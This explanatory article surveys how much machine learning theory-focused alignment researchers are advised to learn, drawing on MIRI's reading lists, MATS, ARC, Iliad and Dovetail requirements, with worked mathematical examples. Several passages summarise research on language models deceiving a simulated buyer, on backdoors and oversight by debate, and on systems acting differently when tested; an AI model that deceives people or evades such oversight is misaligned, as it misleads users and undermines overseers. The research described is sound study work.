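# How Much Machine Learning Theory-Focused Alignment Researchers Are Advised to Learn

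## What theory-focused alignment research is and what counts as knowing machine learning

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what the people who build and use them intend. This is difficult partly because developers train modern systems on data instead of writing their behaviour by hand, and a trained system may pursue the intended goal, a slightly different one, or whatever happened to score well in training. Researchers work on the problem through experiments, mathematics and philosophy. The experiments require machine learning (ML), the discipline of building systems that learn from data, but it is less clear how much ML a mathematician or a philosopher needs. People in the field give conflicting advice: some research groups ask for none, some courses teach a little alongside the theory, and bootcamps teach a month of it.

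Theory-focused alignment research relies mainly on proof, formal modelling or philosophical argument, while empirical alignment research relies mainly on experiments on trained models. MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), a fellowship in Berkeley and London that places newcomers with established researchers, uses much the same division. Its *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks, including an Empirical track for hands-on ML experiments and a Theory track for the mathematical and philosophical principles behind agency and safe reasoning. Each track is a broad area in which individual mentors or groups run streams, each with its own fellowship places and projects.

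### A theorem about trust

Abram Demski has mentored a stream in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are, how they reason and when others can trust them. According to MATS's listing for the stream, *Abram Demski*, he asks when one reasoner with limited computing power should trust another. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he connects this to the practical questions of whether people can justifiably trust AI systems and whether an AI system that can modify itself would keep the properties that make it safe.

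Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove, and it must decide whether to hand its work to a successor. It cannot check all of the successor's proofs in advance, since a successor whose every step it could foresee would add nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Demski wrote with Scott Garrabrant, calls this trust without exact prediction "Vingean reflection." The agent needs a general rule that, for any statement φ, if the successor proves φ, then φ is true.

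The successor could also use the same proof system as the agent. Löb's theorem (1955) states that if a system proves "if I can prove φ, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. An agent that accepts this rule for every φ accepts it when φ is "0 = 1", so it can prove that 0 = 1, which makes its reasoning worthless. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself only on statements it can already prove.

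Results in this area show which assumptions lead to the trap and which avoid it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proves that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once the agents can reason about themselves. It also presents two replacement logics that avoid this problem. Demski's current approach uses probability instead of proof. It relies on Garrabrant induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents AI progress, and he is trying to find conditions under which the first should trust the second. The approach doesn't involve neural networks. Demski acknowledges that the early models are simplified and plans to make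 them more realistic over time.

### An experiment on deception

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical empirical task. The researchers worked with large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In one of their four settings, a model plays the seller of a house. It is given the house's true features and told to persuade a buyer to come to a showing. A second model plays the buyer. After each of the seller's turns, a language model estimates what the buyer now believes about each feature. The researchers then measure the gap between those beliefs and the facts, a score they call belief misalignment.

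Across eight models, about 26% of dialogue turns were deceptive even though the instructions looked harmless. The team then trained a model with a reward that penalised deception, and report 77.6% less of it than in comparable models. Some caution is in order about that last figure, because the researchers' own measure served both as the training signal and as a yardstick of success. Effects elsewhere have been smaller. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model with a deception rate of 21% came down to 17–18% after training towards honesty, and rose to 23–25% after training towards business goals. (The two studies define deception differently, so their percentages do not compare directly.)

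Demski's project would produce a theorem that a reader could check with pen and paper, whereas others can check the deception studies' measurements only by running models. But plenty of theoretical work is about trained networks. The MATS Theory track includes a stream that builds mathematical theories of deep learning from simplified models, and another whose papers often pair a theorem with an experiment. It also includes work on AI welfare, which concerns what it takes for a being's interests to count morally. Theorists therefore differ widely in how closely their work relates to ML, which is one reason a single answer about how much ML to learn is unlikely to fit them all.

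### What training does to a neural network

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of connected nodes that turn an input, such as text, into more and more abstract representations. Each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training changes the weights to improve the outputs.

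The loss is a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training examples, so improving the network means lowering the loss. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

A network with one weight, w, illustrates this. Its output is w × x, and its only training example is x = 2 with correct answer 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is −4, and the loss (the squared error) is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16, so increasing w lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. More steps bring w close to 3. In large models, the same rule adjusts billions or trillions of weights at once.

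Developers train language models in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous quantity of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts what comes next. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reduce deception.

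Two features of this process matter a good deal to theorists. First, the loss covers only the training examples, and many different settings of the weights can fit those examples about equally well while behaving differently elsewhere. How a trained system behaves on new inputs is its generalization, and much of the worry in alignment is that a system will generalize badly in ways training did not reveal. Second, people cannot tell how a system will behave by looking at its weights. Paul Christiano, in *Returning to ARC*, gives the example of a recent model tested on a simple family of mathematics problems. Anyone can run the model and count how often it succeeds, but nobody can predict the success rate by analysing how the model works. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what happens inside such networks.

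### Where newcomers train

Advice to newcomers repeatedly mentions four organisations besides MATS, including ARENA and Iliad. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches ML engineering for AI safety. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs the Iliad Intensive, a three-to-four-week taught course, and the Iliad Fellowship, a longer programme of mentored research. The Intensive resembles ARENA in format, but Iliad tells applicants to expect more mathematics and less coding.

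The PIBBSS Fellowship lasts about three months and pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy with AI safety mentors. The organisation that runs it, formerly called PIBBSS, is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads, is a small non-profit in Berkeley that employs theorists and hosts MATS fellows. Its researchers look for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. They reject a proposed method, often without implementing it, as soon as they can tell a plausible story in which it eventually fails. ARC acknowledges that this approach may miss methods that work because of some structure in realistic models.

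### Four amounts of machine learning knowledge

"Learn some ML" can mean at least four things, and they do not form a ladder on which each rung requires the one below.

Someone with reading knowledge understands how people build and train networks and can follow a paper, but can't write the code. A theorist with this knowledge can read the deception study, notice where the reward came from, and ask what else a model might learn from such a reward. She can also check an assumption in her own proof, such as that a trained system tries to maximise its reward, against what gradient descent does. Of the four, reading knowledge takes the least time to acquire. For someone with university mathematics, a few weeks of textbook chapters, lectures and papers are probably enough, though keeping it current takes longer.

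Learning theory is the mathematics of what a system can learn from data, how fast, and why it generalizes. In one of its simplest results, a learner has N candidate rules and picks one that fits all m training examples. If the examples are drawn independently from the same source as future cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen rule has an error rate on new cases of at most (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m. With a million rules, a thousand examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1.8%.

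The same formula is nearly useless for a large network. A billion 16-bit weights have so many possible settings that ln N is about 11 billion, and the bound guarantees nothing until the number of examples exceeds that. Networks often generalize well from far less data than the bound requires, and much of modern learning theory is an attempt to explain why. People usually learn the subject through a graduate course or through self-study after a proof-based degree, and Iliad teaches it in its Intensive. Learning theory requires no programming, so a person can know it deeply without having trained a network, and many good engineers could not prove the bound above.

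ML engineering is the practical skill of building, training, testing and debugging models in code. Someone with this skill could rebuild the house-selling experiment by connecting the models, collecting the dialogues, computing the score, running the training and finding out why it crashed. ARENA's syllabus is a fair guide to what the skill covers. An optional first week teaches the basics of neural networks and PyTorch, the standard programming library for them. Participants then build and train their own small version of GPT-2, an early language model, before moving on to reinforcement learning and writing tests for models. They spend most of the early days programming in pairs and the last week on a small research project. A month of this requires good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, so a mathematician who has never programmed should expect to need considerably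 more time.

Leading experiments is a separate skill. It involves deciding which experiment is worth running, what to compare it with, and whether a striking result comes from the set-up rather than the model. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, had to decide how to measure deception. An existing measure added up how much the buyer's beliefs changed, so a seller who truthfully corrected a mistake would have scored as deceptive. They instead measured how far the buyer's beliefs were from the truth, and checked the new score against human judgements. Someone can know PyTorch well and still not think to do that. People mostly learn to lead experiments by doing research alongside someone who already can, in a doctorate or a long fellowship. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes a twelve-week full-time programme with at least an hour a week with a mentor, and a possible extension of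 six or twelve months.

### Entry requirements and working needs

Advice about these four amounts often doesn't distinguish between what an applicant must show to get a place (an entry requirement) and what they later need to do the work (a working need).

Applicants to ARC's stream at MATS don't need to have trained a neural network, but they could hardly do the work without learning what one computes. MATS's listing, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, describes mathematical maturity (the ability to read, find and write proofs in unfamiliar areas) as essential, and both a background in ML theory and basic ML engineering as "optional extras". The projects are about neural networks from the first day. Fellows may design algorithms that estimate a network's average output without running it on many samples, or look for counterexamples to algorithms that others have proposed. In a smaller number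 of projects, they implement an algorithm to see how it performs.

A mentor can have good reasons to admit people who know less ML than the work requires. Selection favours skills that are slow to acquire, and mathematical maturity takes years to develop, while the basics of PyTorch take weeks. Colleagues can also help with what a researcher doesn't know. ARC expects a typical fellow to spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. So if a programme doesn't test for ML, that is weak evidence that its researchers work without it.

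Requirements can also go beyond what the work uses. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, whose MATS stream studies how networks represent the world, look for significant experience in engineering or research. A doctorate in any field counts as research experience. A thesis on fluid dynamics, for example, shows that the applicant can finish a hard project alone, though its content may never come up again.

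A mentor who calls ML optional may mean only that applicants can be admitted without it, while a researcher who calls it indispensable may be thinking of the second year on the job. Both can be right about the same position. Neither the listing for Demski's stream nor ARC's makes ML a condition of entry, but a fellow at ARC would have to read deep learning papers to finish a project, while one in Demski's stream who works on trust between two inductors could finish without reading any.

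## The view that mathematical skill comes first and machine learning is optional

Demski, ARC and several other groups that recruit theorists select applicants for mathematical skill and let them decide whether to learn ML. Roughly, they advise newcomers to learn to prove things first and to pick up ML when a problem requires it. Much of this advice goes back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit where Demski and Garrabrant both used to work. MIRI took up alignment around 2003, long before neural networks dominated AI, and for about a decade it published guides for people who wanted to work in the field.

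### What MIRI told its readers to study

In early 2013 Louie Helm of MIRI posted *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, using MIRI's term at the time for what people now call alignment. Helm had first thought the problem was one of programming, but came to see it as mostly mathematics because nobody had yet formalised most of the theory of self-reference and decision-making it needed. When people asked what to learn, his short answer was "Go study math and theoretical computer science." He also gave a list of 22 university subjects, starting with cognitive science and ending with category theory. Machine learning is seventeenth and artificial intelligence eighteenth, while deep learning is only mentioned in a closing line of further topics. A colleague explained in the comments that MIRI wanted to hire great mathematicians and did not need great programmers at that stage.

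Helm did recommend some programming, and that part of his list is now the most outdated. He put functional programming third, ahead of all the mathematics, because he expected people to write the first self-modifying AIs in functional languages, whose code is easier for a machine to check. He added courses on parallel computing and automated program verification for similar reasons. Developers instead built advanced AI by training enormous neural networks, whose behaviour nobody writes as code. The set theory, logic and probability on the list would still look normal on a theorist's reading list today. One old syllabus is weak evidence, but it fits the claim that mathematics stays useful longer than skills chosen by guessing how AI will be engineered.

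Nate Soares began his own path to MIRI with Helm's list, and in November 2014 MIRI replaced it with a guide he had written. Helm had collected subjects that might be useful, whereas Soares wanted to include only what readers needed to follow MIRI's current papers. His first version included neither ML nor an AI textbook.

A reader objected that a theory of safe AI is useless if it relies on simplifications that can't hold for any real program, and that a theorist who doesn't know what real programs do can't tell which simplifications those are. Soares answered with an analogy to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could, in principle, play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end. Shannon needed to understand computation and the rules of chess, but not the tricks that chess programs of the day used. Practical programs took almost another half century to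 beat the world champion. Soares thought that alignment still lacked an equivalent of Shannon's description, since nobody could say formally what safe behaviour was even for a machine with unlimited computing power. He did expect knowledge of modern algorithms to become crucial later.

The analogy to Shannon's work on chess is a good one, but it supports both sides. Another reader pointed out that Shannon knew chess has two players who take turns, and that without knowing this he might have solved the wrong game. Shannon's paper also proposed practical shortcuts for real machines, so he was more concerned with engineering than the story suggests. It is harder for a theorist of AI to tell which facts are as basic as the rules of chess and which only describe temporary techniques.

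*A Guide to MIRI's Research* later included ML again. In it, Soares now recommends Andrew Ng's online course for practical familiarity with ML and the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* for the theory. Both come after set theory, computability, logic and probability, and Soares still describes the research as much closer to pure mathematics than to practical ML. He also tells readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away" and to skip whatever they already know.

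The change followed a shift in MIRI's research plans. MIRI (2016) announced in May of that year that half of its team would spend most of the coming year on a new agenda about ML. Deep learning had made impressive progress with fairly simple methods, and the team wanted to know what would follow if similar methods led to general AI. One of the agenda's eight problems concerned a classifier that learns to recognise tanks. If every training picture of a tank shows a cloudy day and every picture without one shows a sunny day, the training data don't determine how to classify a tank in sunshine. The team wanted a general method by which a system would notice such a case and ask a person. Stating that problem properly requires knowing what it means to fit training data, although work on it could remain entirely theoretical.

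A second announcement that summer, MIRI's *New paper* (2016), explained how the two agendas differed. The ML agenda would help more if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and developed fairly directly from the techniques of the day. The agent foundations agenda was not based on any assumption about when or how people would build advanced AI. From then on, how much ML a MIRI theorist needed depended on which scenario for AI development they were preparing for. Since September 2016, Soares's guide has included a note referring readers to the ML agenda for research directions the guide leaves out.

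In a March 2019 update, MIRI invited people with experience in computer science or software to its workshops and to engineering jobs, and told them that they didn't need to be familiar with its research. It pointed people who wanted to understand the research to *Embedded Agency* and to Garrabrant's exercises on fixed points. A fixed point is an input that a function returns unchanged, such as 2 for f(x) = x/2 + 1. Fixed points arise whenever an agent reasons about itself. If an agent's prediction p of its own action influences what it does, so that the action becomes f(p), then the prediction is correct only when f(p) = p. A fixed point theorem gives conditions under which such a p exists. Garrabrant advised people to take the introductory class in every subfield of mathematics or to learn enough to understand all the fixed point theorems, which he regarded as nearly the same advice.

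Around this time, a researcher who had joined MIRI in 2015 said he had read hardly any of the books on the reading list. He still thought that people who wanted to understand minds from the ground up should learn a lot of mathematics, but he advised anyone planning to study for two years and then ask for a job to talk to someone at MIRI before starting.

By June 2022 MIRI was hiring less and had stopped running its workshops. In a note added to the guide that month, it recommends general advice on independent research and refers further questions to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an organisation better known for experiments than for proofs. In June 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team, but had grown pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing.

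MIRI, which did the most to spread this advice, has stopped funding the research because it thought too little time remained for it to succeed. MIRI praised the team's work and did not suggest that its members had learned too little ML.

### Why put mathematics first

The practical argument is that a mathematician can put off learning ML engineering until a project needs it, but nobody can catch up on learning to prove things halfway through a project. Waiting to learn ML engineering also tends to take less time. Suppose the basics take four weeks to learn and three in ten theory projects need them. Studying in advance always takes four weeks, while waiting takes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 weeks on average and lets the researcher concentrate on what the problem requires. Even if learning mid-project wastes another two weeks each time, the average is only 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 weeks.

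These figures are invented, and the answer would reverse for a project that always needs ML. The calculation also assumes that a theorist notices when a problem needs ML. Someone who has never looked at how training works could build a false assumption into a definition and not notice, because the proofs would still be valid. Reading knowledge of ML gives some protection against this and takes much less time than four weeks of engineering, so the argument for waiting is much stronger for engineering than for ML as a whole.

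There is fair evidence that mathematicians can learn ML later. Jacob Hilton, who mentors ARC's fellows, took his doctorate in set theory, a field far from neural networks. According to MATS, he then worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback and on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size and training. His colleague Victor Lecomte came from computational complexity, and Mike Winer came from statistical physics. Anthropic's safety fellowship requires neither a doctorate nor earlier ML experience, and its successful fellows include physicists and mathematicians. However, all of these people passed a demanding selection, and staff pages don't list those who tried the same move and failed.

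The other main argument is that theorems should outlast today's models. One example from learning theory concerns a gambler who plays K slot machines for T rounds without knowing which pays best. The gambler's regret is the expected loss compared with playing the best machine throughout. If one machine pays £1 on 60% of plays and another pays £1 on 50%, a gambler who plays the worse one 100 times has a regret of 100 × £0.10 = £10. A classic theorem shows that, for any strategy, there is some set of machines on which the regret is at least a constant times √(KT). With 10 machines and 100,000 rounds, √(KT) is 1,000.

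That limit applies to a person, a neural network, or any machine someone may build in fifty years. The proof doesn't depend on how the gambler learns, so it needed no revision when the design behind today's language models appeared in 2017.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician, wants theorems of this generality about alignment. She leads the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that uses learning theory to define what an agent is and what it would mean for one to be aligned. In a December 2023 interview with Will Petillo, she gave several reasons for not concentrating on deep learning. She said the algorithms then in use might not be the ones that lead to general AI. She also said engineers had found out what works in deep learning mostly by trial and error, and nobody had a good mathematical account of why, which makes it hard to prove theorems about it. She also wants the theory to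 cover humans, so that it can describe how an AI system might learn what a person values. If someone works out a theory of deep learning, she hopes to add it to her own.

Her first reason has weakened. The most capable systems of late 2026 are still deep neural networks, so it is harder to defend the guess that something else will replace them before the danger arrives. The reason about humans doesn't depend on that guess, because a theory meant to describe people as well as machines has to be more general than a theory of neural networks.

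However, a theorem that stays relevant because it assumes so little may also be too weak to help an engineer. For example, the bound with ln N in it, which limits the errors of a learner who picks among N rules, holds for every large network but guarantees almost nothing about any of them. The advocates' best reply is that alignment needs certain general facts that no experiment on current models could supply. MATS bases its Theory track on the assumption that scaling up today's empirical methods will not settle some of the hardest questions about agency, optimization and trust. Earlier tests are a weak guide to a system that is much more capable than anything people have tested and may behave differently when it detects this, but an argument from definitions might still apply.

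Theory has to arrive in time to be useful, and Kosoy and MIRI's founders disagree about whether it will. Kosoy said in 2023 that dangerous AI was still "multiple decades" away, which looks long today. She also argued, without relying on that forecast, that if governments manage to slow AI down, they only gain time, and somebody must have useful work to do with it. For a newcomer, short timelines are a reason against slow theory of every kind, but they aren't obviously a reason for a theorist to spend the first months on PyTorch, since that also takes up scarce time.

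### What the groups ask for

ARC recruits mainly for visiting posts of about ten weeks, which it offers all year round. Most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science, and ARC describes experience of empirical ML as "a plus". It also accepts expressions of interest from engineers who would automate its research with AI. Most of its permanent staff started as visitors. Candidates can apply directly for a permanent post, but ARC says the requirements are "significantly higher". In its 2023 hiring round, ARC expected to make direct permanent offers only to people with a visible research record, and it tested applicants with three hours of puzzles in mathematics and computer science.

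A tiny version of one ARC problem, estimating a network's average output, shows how the mathematics leads into ML. A student of probability could solve it without knowing any deep learning. In this version, a single node multiplies its two inputs by weights 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

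A second layer makes the calculation much harder. Its nodes receive outputs from the first layer, which are no longer normally distributed and are usually correlated with one another. With more layers, an exact answer soon becomes infeasible. ARC has tried to carry a few summary statistics forward from layer to layer, beginning with the means and variances, and in 2023 it listed fixing flaws in this method among its typical problems. The accuracy of such an approximation depends on the weights that training produces, so a mathematician who reaches this stage is studying deep learning and will need to know a fair amount about it.

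Kosoy asks for the most experience with proofs. For her places in the 2026 PIBBSS fellowship, she required a strong mathematical background and research experience that included proving non-trivial original theorems. A publication or preprint was highly desirable. She didn't ask for formal credentials or ML engineering, though her typical applicant is a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science. In a typical project, the fellow explains an existing idea from her agenda more rigorously than before, sometimes with new proofs of basic results.

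Kosoy's agenda requires her fellows to know learning theory in depth, but not ML engineering. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* begins with computational complexity, functional analysis, probability and category theory. It then covers statistical learning theory, slot-machine problems like the one above, and half a dozen research papers on reinforcement learning, most of which prove limits on regret. That is more learning theory than many ML engineers ever encounter, but the list contains nothing on how to build or debug a network. Kosoy adds that she hasn't read every entry cover to cover.

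Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, comes closest to requiring no ML at all. For its ten-week 2026 fellowship, it wanted people ready to start research at the level of graduate mathematics, whether they were unusually keen undergraduates or postdocs, and considered no other specific knowledge essential. Its leaders describe the research as purely mathematical, with no ML "per se", though they expect the theorems to apply to ML systems.

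One of the problems that Dovetail suggested to applicants in 2025 shows how that could work. It starts from a published theorem that if an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) can achieve every goal in a certain set, the policy must contain enough information to reconstruct the whole environment. A sufficiently capable agent therefore has a model of its world, however it was trained. But the set of goals is so demanding that real agents may not qualify, so the project is to find a more plausible set that leads to the same conclusion. A fellow could write that proof without knowing ML, but someone who knows what trained agents can and can't do has a better chance of choosing a realistic set.

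Newcomers to Dovetail have a lot to learn, but not about ML, and a month at an engineering bootcamp would not get them started sooner. The group estimates that a fellow needs about six weeks to see how the concepts of agent foundations relate to the research problems. Its leader had estimated three months after an earlier round, which produced explanatory articles and a couple of small results but no papers.

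The MATS Theory track covers a wider range of work, so MATS keeps its general criteria broad. Fellows must be able to direct their own research, reason formally (with proofs, probability, type theory, dynamical systems or something comparable) and write clearly about abstract ideas. MATS cares less about an applicant's field than about evidence of hard formal work, ideally in writing that a mentor can read. Mentors then add their own conditions. Those in the stream on theories of deep learning, for example, ask for knowledge of tools from statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics, while those in the streams for philosophers have different requirements.

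Demski requires applicants to his stream to be able to read and write proofs and to have some fluency in probability and expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Beyond that, he says in his MATS listing that the quality of fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill.

Multiplying the skills instead of adding them makes a large difference. If each skill is scored out of 10, someone with 5 in both gets 25, while someone with 9 in philosophy and 1 in mathematics gets 9, although both have ten points in total. Someone with 10 and 0 gets 0. The rule also suggests studying the weaker subject. If the philosopher with 9 and 1 raises her mathematics to 3, her score triples to 27, whereas raising her philosophy to 10 would increase it only to 10.

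Demski's explanation is less strict than his formula. He thinks that a deep philosopher with hardly any mathematics "could be an OK fit", though they would probably find it difficult to write proofs and check other people's. A superb mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are worth having. The rule is therefore best taken as a warning against being very weak in either skill. ML isn't one of the factors he multiplies; if it were, an applicant with none would score zero, however good their other skills. ARC's "plus" works more like a term in a sum, so an applicant with no ML can still score well on other skills.

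| Programme | Proof record | Degree | Coding | ML knowledge | What the work then uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, visiting researchers | Strong theoretical background; far more for direct permanent posts | None required | Not asked | Empirical ML a plus | Mathematics of neural networks |
| MATS, ARC stream | Mathematical maturity | Level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university | Small experiments an optional extra | ML theory an optional extra | The same, with some implementation |
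| Kosoy's PIBBSS places, 2026 | Original, non-trivial theorems | None required; typically doctoral student or postdoc | Not asked | Learning theory a bonus | Learning theory and reinforcement learning theory |
| Dovetail, 2026 | Ready for graduate-level research; paid proposal | None required | Not asked | Not asked | Probability, information theory, dynamical systems |
| MATS, Theory track in general | Hard formal work, ideally in writing | None required | Not asked | Not asked | Varies by stream |
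| MATS, Demski's stream | Can read and write proofs | None required | Not asked | Not asked | Probability, decision theory, logic |

Most of the people who require so little ML know a good deal of it themselves. Christiano wrote his doctorate on statistical learning theory and ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, and Hilton also worked at OpenAI. Kosoy spent years in industry as an algorithm engineer, mainly in computer vision, before she turned to alignment. Demski expects his theory to yield advice for engineers who build language models, and in a second line of work he tries to guess that advice early.

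A programme's entry bar depends on what its mentors are prepared to teach, and people outside the programme don't have those mentors. A fellow at ARC who makes a naive assumption about trained networks will probably hear about it at the next weekly meeting. An independent researcher with the same mathematics and the same gap in machine learning has nobody to point out the mistake, and so has more reason to acquire a reading knowledge of machine learning before choosing a problem.

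### Public funders who want theorists

Government bodies have also begun to look for mathematicians who have never worked on AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in 2025 and published lists of open problems for people in different disciplines. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* is written for specialists in how much computation problems require. Many of its questions concern debate, a proposed way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't check directly. Two systems argue, and a human judge decides which gave the more true and useful information. This resembles a kind of game that complexity theorists already study, in which a weak verifier questions a much stronger prover who may be lying.

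Some of the questions can be studied without a trained model. In one recent version of debate, the proof that a suitable player exists relies on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. AISI suspects that no faster algorithm will work, and asks for a proof or a counterexample. Another question concerns backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a system misbehave only on particular inputs. AISI wants a natural class of functions that can be efficiently defended against backdoors but not efficiently learned from examples. Other problems on the list are partly experimental. For example, a proof about debate may assume that pieces of evidence are independent, and AISI asks how to test this in practice. AISI holds that high confidence in alignment will require both formal guarantees and empirical observation.

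According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, so roughly one in thirteen succeeded. The fund mainly suits established researchers, because applicants had to belong to a university, research body, non-profit or suitable company (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). AISI has closed applications and thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

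A second British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), supports smaller groups that do take newcomers. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail among its active projects, along with Kosoy's agenda and a project on singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how systems learn. Dovetail's 2026 fellows did not need to know any ML, but ARIA's support required them to live in the UK and finish by mid-August.

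## The view that theorists need a working knowledge of deep learning

Iliad and several MATS mentors ask for more ML than Dovetail, which asks for none, but less than the engineering bootcamps. They expect theorists to understand in some mathematical detail how neural networks learn, and in many cases to run small experiments, but not to become engineers. This requires a reading knowledge of ML, a good deal of learning theory, and enough ML engineering to train a toy network and examine its behavior.

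The main reason for theorists to learn deep learning is that their theory is supposed to be about deep learning systems. Iliad thinks it increasingly likely that the first AI with general abilities will be one of these systems, yet nobody has a satisfying account of why deep learning works. A theorist who has trained a few networks can also test a conjecture on a toy model in an afternoon, and so can avoid spending a month trying to prove something false. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies agency, thinks hands-on experience is useful even for theoretical work, because he treats current ML systems as a source of data about agents, alongside biology and economics (*Study Guide*, 2021).

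### A month of mathematics and a day of engineering

The Iliad Intensive is the fullest example of this approach. About twenty people wrote the materials for the April 2026 cohort, and Iliad has since published them. The technical prerequisites are deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory, and some theoretical computer science. Iliad also calls general mathematical maturity very valuable.

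Students worked from 10am to 6pm, five days a week for four weeks, which Iliad counts as about 6.5 hours of learning a day. The published materials contain 19 one-day modules in five clusters: alignment, learning, interpretability (with abstractions and representations), agency, and safety guarantees. The April timetable had one more day, on the alignment field. Sorting the modules by what students learn gives a different breakdown.

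| What the day is about | Days | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| How and why systems learn | 5 | Limits on any learner; puzzles of deep learning; singular learning theory; training dynamics; data attribution |
| Agents, values and abstractions | 5 | Learning rewards from people; ideal agents; agent foundations; world models; concepts that different agents share |
| What happens inside networks | 3 | Reverse-engineering networks; how they represent beliefs; proofs about their behaviour |
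| Alignment in general | 2 | The problem itself; what developers do about it |
| Oversight and hidden behaviour | 2 | Debate; secret messages and backdoors |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | Proofs or programming |
| ML engineering | 1 | Building, training and running models |

About ten of the 19 days deal mainly with neural networks, but only one covers ML engineering. Students also do practical exercises on the reverse-engineering day, including training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal activity into more readable parts. On the reinforcement learning day, they can choose to write code. A student who did all the programming would still spend most of the month on mathematics.

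On the engineering morning, students split into two groups by experience. They learn the parts of a PyTorch training program: arrays of numbers, the training loop, the automatic calculation of gradients, and the main network designs. They also learn practical skills that a mathematics degree is unlikely to cover, such as renting processors, keeping records of experiments and saving a half-trained model. In the afternoon, they follow a language model from raw text to its final training and build two of its components step by step, including attention, which lets the model relate words to one another.

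Iliad aims for participants to be able to follow the rest of the course and run their own experiments. That seems realistic for someone who already writes Python and has studied deep learning on paper. A day is too short to make anyone an engineer, though, and a student who has never programmed will probably remember only fragments.

Mathematics departments have begun to teach a similar mixture. Yevgeny Liokumovich teaches Mathematics for AI Safety, the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* for autumn 2026, in Toronto and online. Six of its ten weeks of topics cover how networks scale, learn, represent information or fail under attack, including one week on how developers train language models. The other four cover game theory, oversight, formal guarantees and agency. The course has no formal prerequisites and no week on engineering. Iliad's curriculum is one of its two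 suggested readings. Students spend the last two weeks presenting research projects, which determine their grades.

### What the learning days add

The learning cluster begins with three requirements for any powerful learner. Its set of candidate rules must include a good one, its data must distinguish that rule from rules that fit by luck, and it must find the rule in a reasonable time. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable rule and favours those with short programs, meets the first two requirements but fails the third completely. Deep networks somehow seem to meet all three, which classical theory didn't predict.

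Each of the next three days covers one possible explanation, and two of them show what a theorist would miss by learning only the classical theory. Singular learning theory starts from the fact that a network can compute nearly the same thing with many different weight settings. Suppose a model has one weight, w, whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 lie between −0.01 and 0.01, an interval of length 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, they lie between −0.1 and 0.1, an interval ten times as long.

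The length of the interval grows as ε^(1/2) in one case and ε^(1/4) in the other, where ε is the largest loss allowed. The exponent is called the local learning coefficient, λ. A smaller λ means more settings are nearly as good as the best one, so the model behaves as if it had fewer weights.

The coefficient, λ, matters because it appears in a formula by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe about Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner gives every weight setting a probability and raises the probability of those that fit the data. It gives more probability to regions of weights where nL + λ ln n is smaller. Here n is the number of examples and L is the lowest average loss in the region. Suppose a simple region has λ = 5, and a complex one has λ = 10 but a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example. With 1,000 examples, the simple region's higher loss adds 10 to its total, while the complex region's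 higher λ adds 5 × ln 1,000, or about 35, so the simple region gets more probability. With 10,000 examples, the two amounts are 100 and about 46, so the complex region gets more.

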